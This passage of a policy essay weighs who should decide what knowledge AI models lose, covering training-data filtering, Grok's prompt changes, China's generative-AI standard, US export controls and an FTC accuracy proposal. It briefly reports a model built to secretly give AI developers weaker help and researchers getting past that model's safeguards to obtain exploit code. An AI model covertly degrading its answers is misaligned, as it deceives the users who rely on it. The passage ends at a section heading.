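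Chen and colleagues had to make choices that were partly matters of policy. A lower threshold removes more weapons knowledge but starts to damage knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, and someone has to decide how much damage is acceptable. Good test results also did not guarantee a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, sorted artificial examples better than their other classifiers, but when they added it as a second step in the filter, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. They left the question of fine-tuning to later work.

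It is hard to know how widely companies filter the training data of the models they release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that private AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks.

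### The same discretion over politics

This view does not limit a developer's discretion to knowledge about weapons. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had to explain three changes to what its chatbot Grok said about politics. All three involved the instructions given to the model rather than its weights.

In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, require review of changes and set up round-the-clock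 monitoring.

In July, Grok's published instructions were changed to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's account does not attribute the change to a rogue employee. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The update, which xAI said was independent of the underlying language model, included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

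A developer can also use its discretion against competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed that the model would give people building advanced language models weaker help without telling them. In the original text, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic listed feature steering among the possible methods and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals.

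Moonshot's record also shows that voluntary disclosure can be uneven. The company published a before-and-after comparison for hacking. The figures for politics came from NIST, which found an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The test did not establish whether Moonshot had chosen those restrictions.

### The developers' replies

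Developers can reply that every model reflects somebody's choices about what to train on, so taking the decision away from companies means giving it to someone else. If a government decides, its abuse of that power could affect every model instead of one. This argument is strong for knowledge of the 1989 killings, which a government wants removed. It is weaker for pathogens, because the public has an interest in every developer taking precautions.

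Supporters of this view can also point out that xAI and Anthropic backed down. xAI withdrew the instructions that had caused the trouble. Anthropic changed its policy within two days of Fable's release and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. Requests that trigger the restriction now go to a less powerful Claude model, and users of Anthropic's apps get a notice.

But in each case critics had written evidence. Anthropic had described its restriction in the system card, and Grok's instructions were in plain English. After xAI began publishing them, reporters could see the July line about political incorrectness and notice when the company deleted it. A change to training data or weights leaves no comparable sentence for users to find, so there may be no outcry if the developer doesn't disclose it.

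Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that developers take guarantees about how a model behaves in use as seriously as their published descriptions of how it should behave. The company would still decide what knowledge to remove, but users could hold it to its guarantees. These would be stronger if someone could check them, or if breaking them had legal consequences, as it would under a US consumer protection proposal.

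### The four requests

The developers' case is strongest for the pathogen protocol. A company can filter it out before release, measure how much the filtering damages the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, and adjust the filter's threshold, as Anthropic's researchers did. Competition does little to keep the protocol out of models, because one developer that declines to filter can supply what all the others have removed. A standard like Moonshot's would even allow a company to release the protocol once a rival's model could provide it.

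Under this view, an American developer could refuse Beijing's request to remove knowledge of the 1989 killings, or grant it in the hope of entering the Chinese market. *Zhang* suggests that people who objected would lose in an American court. If the developer granted the request, readers would have to rely on other models that still covered the killings, and they would have to know to consult one.

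If developers decided, they would treat a request to delete satire of a religion as a business decision, weighing customers who might take offence against those who want the jokes. Large companies with customers in many countries may all decide that keeping the satire isn't worth the trouble, and satirists would then have to rely on smaller developers and open-weight models. Neither the satirists nor the believers would have a right to a hearing.

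Competition protects the person with the old conviction least. He may not use the model, so he can't put pressure on the company by leaving, and customers who want the information have no reason to leave on his behalf. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, could complain of a false accusation, but a man whose conviction is real has little prospect of a defamation claim, and the developer can ignore his letter.

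## The view that governments should decide

Governments already restrict some kinds of knowledge by law. Supporters of this view want elected legislatures, or agencies that answer to them, to decide what AI developers must remove. Developers would carry out these decisions and could contest them, but would not have the final say.

### The case for the state

Protecting people from mass harm is a basic duty of the state, which would have to deal with an epidemic or a failed power grid. A company that leaves a pathogen protocol in its model would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. A law can also bind every developer in a country, so that no domestic company could undo its competitors' precautions.

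Governments know things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build a weapon, and nuclear laboratories know which technical details are secret. A private company can't lawfully compile a list of nuclear secrets to filter out of its training data. This is partly why Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

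Another argument is that governments are accountable to voters, who can remove legislators, whereas users can't vote out the management of an AI company. Citizens can also read a statute, campaign against it and challenge it in court. This argument depends on the rules being public.

### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas other state secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Act, even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without seeing a government document, may not be free to publish it.

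The government tried to enforce this rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren, of a federal court in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication. He did not think the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would curtail the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

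The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, which contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in November. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment.

Morland had assembled a secret from mostly public pieces, and people fear an AI model could do the same with a pathogen protocol. Unusually, the born-secret rule covers this situation, because it does not depend on anyone copying a secret document. But the case also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once someone else has the information. An order to one AI developer would have the same weakness if another had already published weights that contained the knowledge. A similar rule for biology would also restrict far more people, since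 universities worldwide teach virology and hospitals depend on it.

### What China requires of a model

China has some of the world's most detailed rules on what a model may generate. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as that which incites subversion, harms the national image or promotes terrorism. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a company needs to complete registration before launching a chatbot. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI ethics and risk monitoring but no new list of forbidden content.

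The details are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, and these include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability, as well as promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.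 No item names biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, although the items on national security and on content prohibited by other laws could cover them.

Providers have to check both what goes into a model and what comes out.

| Subject of the check | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
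| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to elicit risky content | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
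| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The rule on sources can exclude a great deal of lawful material, because a source may be an entire website. If 6% of a news archive's million pages break the rules, the provider must leave out the other 940,000 as well. Providers who use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where people have been much freer to publish Chinese-language accounts of the 1989 killings.

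The last row of the table is meant to stop models from refusing too much. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. This guards against a model that refuses to discuss China at all, but only weakly against one that refuses to discuss a single subject. The smallest permitted question bank has 500 questions, so 20 on history make up 4% of it. A model could refuse all 20, answer everything else and still be within the 5% limit. Repeating the official account of an event also counts as answering.

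Providers compile their own list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist core values. They update the list at least weekly and the test questions at least monthly, which lets them respond to new events without waiting for new legislation. Because each provider compiles its own list, outsiders cannot tell from the standard which names and dates are on it, and a company worried about its registration has a strong incentive to add more.

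Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Grok in France and Turkey

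Democracies also restrict some statements about history. Denying the Holocaust has been a crime in France since 1990. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, Newsday reported. The comments had a million views, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports that three ministers filed a complaint and that the Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X. The office said it would also analyse how the AI works.

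Grok later called the post wrong and cited evidence of the murders, according to the German broadcaster DW, but the investigation continued. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Elon Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Investigating judges took over the case in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, xAI and others under formal investigation, a step towards a possible trial but not a finding of guilt. The case also covers alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent handling of data, so its outcome may have little bearing on Holocaust denial by a chatbot.

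In July 2025, the same week it praised Hitler, Grok answered some questions in Turkish with vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and to religious values. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and within a day or so a court there ordered about 50 Grok posts blocked to protect public order. Insulting the president is punishable in Turkey by up to four years in prison.

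French law against Holocaust denial protects a documented fact. A developer could hardly comply by deleting what its model knows about Auschwitz, because the model would then be more likely to repeat a denier's claims. Turkey's insult laws protect the dignity of leaders and believers, and a remark can be insulting even if it is true. A developer that wanted to avoid legal risk in Turkey would therefore have to suppress some accurate criticism and a good deal of satire.

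### Control over releases

The US government took a different approach in 2026, which focused on when and to whom companies released their models. In April Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that called for secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

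Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. The company argued that other public models could find the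 same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government lifted the ban after 18 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic had added a single filter against the technique, and a Commerce Department centre reviewed the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

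While the ban was in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for permission to launch them more widely. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Lutnick's word "approve" fits that description better than the order's "voluntary". But the system still depends partly on cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, and that companies that do take part may face more probing questions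 about their training data.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement. Voters cannot judge rules they haven't seen, so the secrecy weakens the democratic argument for leaving these decisions to government.

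China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools would leave the technology available in China. But if putting weights online counts as exporting them, Chinese developers of open-weight models might have to remove hacking skills before publication, as Moonshot partly did, or withhold the weights.

### Whether the rules reach the weights

None of these governments has required a developer to prove that a model no longer holds certain knowledge. The Turkish court blocked posts, and French prosecutors are investigating a published statement, although they also want to know how the system produced it. The US government accepted a filter, which leaves the knowledge in the model.

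China's rules come closest to regulating the weights. The standard applies its 90% pass rate to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter. A hidden instruction might still help, because it influences the answer before the model gives it. But a developer that wants to pass reliably will probably train the model to avoid the listed risks, and the standard recommends further training on safety examples. The Interim Measures go further by requiring a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as additional training, and report it to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain their models to keep the content from recurring, but the final version has no such deadline.

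Even these rules mostly require developers to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. A model that knows about a forbidden subject and reliably declines to discuss it passes the refusal test. The standard mentions machine unlearning only as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Filtering training data does prevent a model from learning some things, but the developer can pass with up to 4% unacceptable material in the hand-checked sample.

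Restrictions that a Chinese developer has trained into an open-weight model stay in the model wherever people download it, including countries whose voters had no say in them, whereas a filter can be limited to one country. If several governments imposed conflicting rules on the weights of one model, the developer would have to make separate versions or release only the most restrictive one.

But rules about outputs are often too weak for hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they have published the weights. A government that wants to keep a pathogen protocol out of such a model therefore has to act before publication. US law may make that difficult. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that Supreme Court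 rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### One power for weapons and dissent

A government that can order the removal of weapons knowledge can use the same power against its critics. It would already have inspectors, access to unreleased models and companies used to following instructions. China's list of prohibited content includes both inciting terrorism and harming the national image, and providers use the same keyword libraries and test questions for both.

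Critics in the United States worry that officials could demand favours from a company that can't earn anything from a model until the government approves it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could begin by asking for useful safety measures and go on to restrict speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" the Trump administration secretly demanding unconstitutional content rules as a condition of release. It cites the administration's order against "woke AI" and its legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Neither organisation documents such a demand, though outsiders would have trouble discovering one because the framework is unpublished.

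Defenders of this view reply that courts and legislatures can limit the power. The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule gives this some support. It dates from 1946 and applies to one defined subject, and no administration has managed to turn it into a general ban on criticism. But *The Progressive* argued that secrecy about the bomb stifled debate over nuclear policy, so even a narrow rule had a political drawback.

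In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards. The Court required that the censor prove a film was unprotected speech, that any ban before a court ruling be brief, and that the court decide promptly. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing system regardless. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

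Just Security, an online law journal, predicted that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. The events of June 2026 make this less reassuring, because the Commerce Department could use existing export controls instead of a new permit system. Its order took effect at once, and the dispute ended in negotiation. A company losing money every day may give in to the government even if it would eventually win in court.

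Users may find it even harder to challenge informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a lawsuit by social media users who accused officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Someone who suspects that an official privately pressed a company to remove certain history from its model would face the same difficulty and have less evidence.

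Courts also differ in how much they restrain governments. A judge approved the Turkish order against Grok, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The reply is therefore strongest for countries with a narrow public statute and judges willing to rule against the government. In other countries, the government would have the same technical power to remove knowledge, with few limits on its use.

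### How the four requests would fare

The case for government control is strongest for the pathogen protocol. A legislature could define narrowly what must be removed, rely on experts with access to secret intelligence and bind every developer in the country. It would still have to decide how much ordinary virology models could lose in the process, and how to deal with open-weight models from abroad. A national law could not recall those models, so the government would need either agreements with other governments or controls on companies that host them.

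The request to delete the 1989 killings is the worst case. A Chinese official could classify this history as harmful to the national image or social stability, and no independent court would stop the deletion. In the United States, the First Amendment should defeat an open order to remove it, but would offer less protection against a private request that a company chose not to contest.

If governments decided, whether a model could satirize a religion would depend on the country. France has no general law against blasphemy, while Turkey punishes insults to religious values in some circumstances, so a joke that is lawful in Paris might lead to prosecution in Ankara. Elections do little to protect such satire, because a majority may want it removed and a politician has little to gain from defending an unpopular satirist.

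The man with the old conviction would do better if governments decided than if developers did. Since 1974, Britain has allowed many people to treat old convictions as "spent", and a legislature could extend that idea to AI models. On paper, even China's standard would help him, because it generally requires providers to get a person's consent before training a model on his personal information and obliges them to accept complaints. But a legislature writes general rules, so someone else would have to decide whether his conviction was old enough, and whether he had since become a public figure whose past should be known to voters.

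## The view that the law should forbid hidden alteration of answers

On this view, nobody may secretly steer a model away from accurate answers, whether the instruction comes from a company's management or a government. Consumer protection law would enforce the rule, much as it punishes a dealer who rolls back a car's odometer. A developer could still remove knowledge from a model, but would have to tell its users.

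A ban on hidden alteration would fix a weakness in relying on competition, because customers can't switch models to avoid missing knowledge they don't know about. It would also spare officials from having to list forbidden subjects, since in principle they only have to compare what a company promised with what it built. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more people get their information through them.

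A regulator can also demand records that users never see. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, according to the trade news site PPC Land. That inquiry concerned children, but the FTC could use the same power to ask what a developer had removed from a model.

### From federal purchasing to consumer law

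The US government first applied the idea to its own purchases. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and developers must not build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and systemic racism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order also lets suppliers meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a model's hidden instructions.

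The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write these principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a usage policy and a technical description of the model. Agencies also need a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. These measures might not reveal an edit to the weights, because a supplier could accurately disclose a model's hidden instructions after removing its knowledge of a subject.

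A second order, Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, extended the idea to the private market and used it to challenge state laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. The order instead gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Its main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

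The 90-day deadline passed on 11 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* gives that as the day the FTC issued its statement, apparently confusing the deadline with the date of issue. Moriarty (2026) recalls in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the deadline passed with no statement and that some observers assumed the FTC had dropped the idea. After a 2–0 vote, the FTC published a proposal on 1 July and invited comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

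### What the FTC would treat as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since the 1980s, the FTC has used a three-part test for deception. A company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead people. The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably. The statement, omission or act must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

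The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It cites marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". It also cites a finding that more than 90% of users do not check a chatbot's answers. A company that makes this promise and then deliberately steers its model towards an undisclosed goal may therefore be deceiving its customers.

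The company's motive makes no difference, and obeying a state law is no excuse. Ordinary hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits, do not violate the law. However, a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

One of the FTC's examples is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Another, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, is a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. The second example matters for removal because a model can leave out a massacre without ever making a false statement. The FTC's reasoning doesn't depend on how the answers are altered, so it should apply to unlearning and filtered training data as well as to hidden instructions.

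Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, stresses that the theory covers claims about a model rather than statements by the model. A company may build a chatbot with a strong political slant if it doesn't lead people to expect otherwise.

### How disclosure cures it

In a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". These must make clear that the company is putting other goals ahead of what users asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more surprising the goal, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Anthropic would probably have failed this standard when it released Claude Fable 5, because it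 mentioned the model's hidden restriction on helping AI developers only in a long technical document.

Disclosure seems harder when one company builds a model and another offers it to users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that a business that adapts a leading model for its customers could face enforcement even if it can't control much of what the model does. A bank might build a customer service tool on an open-weight model without knowing that the developer had removed some of the model's knowledge. The developer's notice would be on a download page that the bank's customers never visit. To protect those customers, the developer would have to tell the bank, and the bank would have to pass on anything relevant.

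### Two silent removals

Suppose one developer secretly removes from its model any knowledge of a technique for breaking into web servers, and another does the same with knowledge of a protest movement. Both developers advertise their models as accurate, and both models still write fluently about related subjects.

| Question | Cyberattack technique | Protest movement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer change the model deliberately? | Yes | Yes |
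| Do some users get less than the advertising implied? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the developer tell them? | No | No |
| How would the FTC probably treat it? | As an exempt security limit | As possible deception |
| Could the developer do it with a prominent notice? | Yes | Yes |

The first three answers are the same, so the difference in treatment comes from a footnote that exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that these exemptions may be sensible policy but do not follow from the law of deception. An undisclosed safety limit steers a user away from her goal just as much as an undisclosed political one. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, wants the agency either to apply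 the rule to every hidden goal or to produce evidence that consumers expect some and not others.

Such evidence might exist. Most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help hackers but don't expect its developer to have removed information about a protest. The FTC could test this with a survey, but it cites none. Some customers would also have different expectations. For example, a hospital's security team might buy a model to test its own servers and need a hacking technique that the developer removed.

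A rule based on users' expectations is also a weak defence against open censorship. If all the major developers removed information about the protest movement from their models and the public knew, users would no longer be misled, so the rule would not forbid the removal. A developer could also stretch the exemption by calling the removal of protesters' advice on encrypted messaging a security measure.

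The rule therefore treats the two cases differently only while both removals are secret, and only because the FTC has written in an exception for one of them. Once both developers post a clear notice, the rule permits both removals.

### Whether the FTC can override state law

After xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing its original law. Colorado then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC maintains that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It worries that developers afraid of liability for discrimination will quietly alter accurate answers to make results more even across groups. The FTC also mentions California, but ICLE, a research centre that favours light regulation, complains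 that the FTC does not analyse the state laws it criticises.

The FTC argues that a state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with the FTC Act, and that federal law prevails in a conflict. But the FTC does not identify a law that requires deception. Colorado can require a company to change its model without requiring it to hide the change, so the company can obey the state and tell its users what it changed. The FTC's own position on disclosure therefore weakens its claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. Although ICLE would like uniform national rules, it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law.

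A state law can also be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might argue that laws like Colorado's encourage secret distortion by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed replies that the burden of disclosure is not enough to create a conflict. Moriarty adds that the Supreme Court has narrowed this kind of argument and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called the doctrine incoherent. The FTC committed itself to very little, writing only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts".

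An FTC policy statement is also a weak tool for this purpose because it explains how the agency reads an existing law but doesn't bind companies, the states or the courts. To create a binding national rule, the FTC would need a much longer process with hearings and court review.

### Who decides what is accurate

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, compare the policy to one for newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. The groups say Americans would call this censorship, and they see no reason to treat AI differently. They warn that a later FTC could use the same power over models' answers about climate science, vaccines or American history.

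Like those who want developers to decide, they argue that every model reflects somebody's choices, so there is no unaltered version to return to. Individual facts can be right or wrong, but Sayyed points out that nobody can identify the single most accurate advice about a marriage. According to TechFreedom, a technology policy group, this is why the FTC has declined to police promises of "fairness and balance".

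The FTC's examples, which include "equity" and the avoidance of unequal effects on different groups but no model that flatters the president, strengthen the suspicion that it has a political aim. The proposal's main evidence that companies distort facts on purpose is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to correct bias as making a model less accurate. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) says the premise that a model's answers are inherently neutral and reliable is flawed. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men were more aggressive in looking for jobs, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that bias would make the recommendations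 more accurate.

The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect, and leaving editorial judgment alone. Moriarty's reading of the proposal supports this. But the reply is stronger against a company that made a specific promise than against one that used a slogan. Sayyed regards much of the marketing the FTC quotes as puffery, vague boasting that the law doesn't treat as a promise. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them.

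ICLE points out that companies already warn users about errors. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings are a poor defence for someone who secretly removes knowledge, because they prepare users for mistakes but not for deliberate omissions.

Sayyed's alternative would limit the rule to objectively checkable claims, such as whether a system used particular sources or avoided particular data. This would suit removal better than it suits political slant. A company's records can show whether it ran an unlearning procedure on accounts of a protest. If the company had told customers that it removed no political history, the FTC could prove the claim false without deciding which account of the protest is best. But the rule would be narrower, and a developer could avoid it by making no such claim.

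The three digital rights groups would rather require developers to disclose facts, such as a model's training sources and hidden instructions, than make them admit to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about hidden instructions. A developer that changed a model's weights would also have to disclose what it had removed.

This leaves half of the original principle mostly without an enforcer. The FTC Act applies to companies, so the agency could sue a developer that secretly removed something at an official's request, but not the official. The agency would also have to be willing to sue, and it wrote this proposal because the president told it to and currently has no commissioners from the opposing party. State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer protection laws, may be more willing to bring a case that embarrasses the White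 House.

### Applying the rule to the four requests

A rule against secrecy does not require developers to remove anything, so a company could comply while leaving the pathogen protocol in its model. A company that wanted to remove the protocol might even have reason to hesitate, because the FTC's exemption covers only cybersecurity and content "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". Scientists lawfully publish much virology research, and it is unclear whether a particular protocol would fall outside the First Amendment's protection. The developer could protect itself by announcing that it had removed methods for making pathogens more dangerous, without giving details that would help an attacker.

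The rule would do more to protect knowledge of the 1989 killings. A developer that secretly removed this knowledge from a model sold to Americans as accurate would be doing roughly what the FTC describes, and wanting to please the Chinese government would not be a defence. If the developer posted a notice, users would at least know to look elsewhere. But it could then continue to leave the killings out, and an American law would not help people who use the model in China.

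Accuracy is a poor measure of satire, because a joke about a religion is neither correct nor incorrect. A company that advertised a model able to write comedy on any subject would be making a false claim if it had secretly removed religious satire. A company that promised less could probably remove it without saying so, especially if the FTC accepted Sayyed's narrower version of the rule.

The man with the old conviction fares badly under this view, because the information he wants removed is true. A notice that the developer had deleted his criminal record would reveal that he had one. A general notice that the company removes some old convictions at the request of the people concerned might work, but he still couldn't make the company accept his request. A state law that gave him that right would require a change to a model's truthful answers, which Executive Order 14365 set out to prevent.

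## The view that courts and privacy regulators should decide, as they do for search results

People in the EU can make a search engine stop showing certain links when someone searches for their name. They ask the company first, and if it refuses they can go to a privacy regulator or a court. Supporters of this view want a similar arrangement for AI models. Developers would handle the requests, but regulators and judges would set the test for granting them and make the final decision. The man with the old conviction could then appeal if a developer refused or ignored his request.

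### Google Spain

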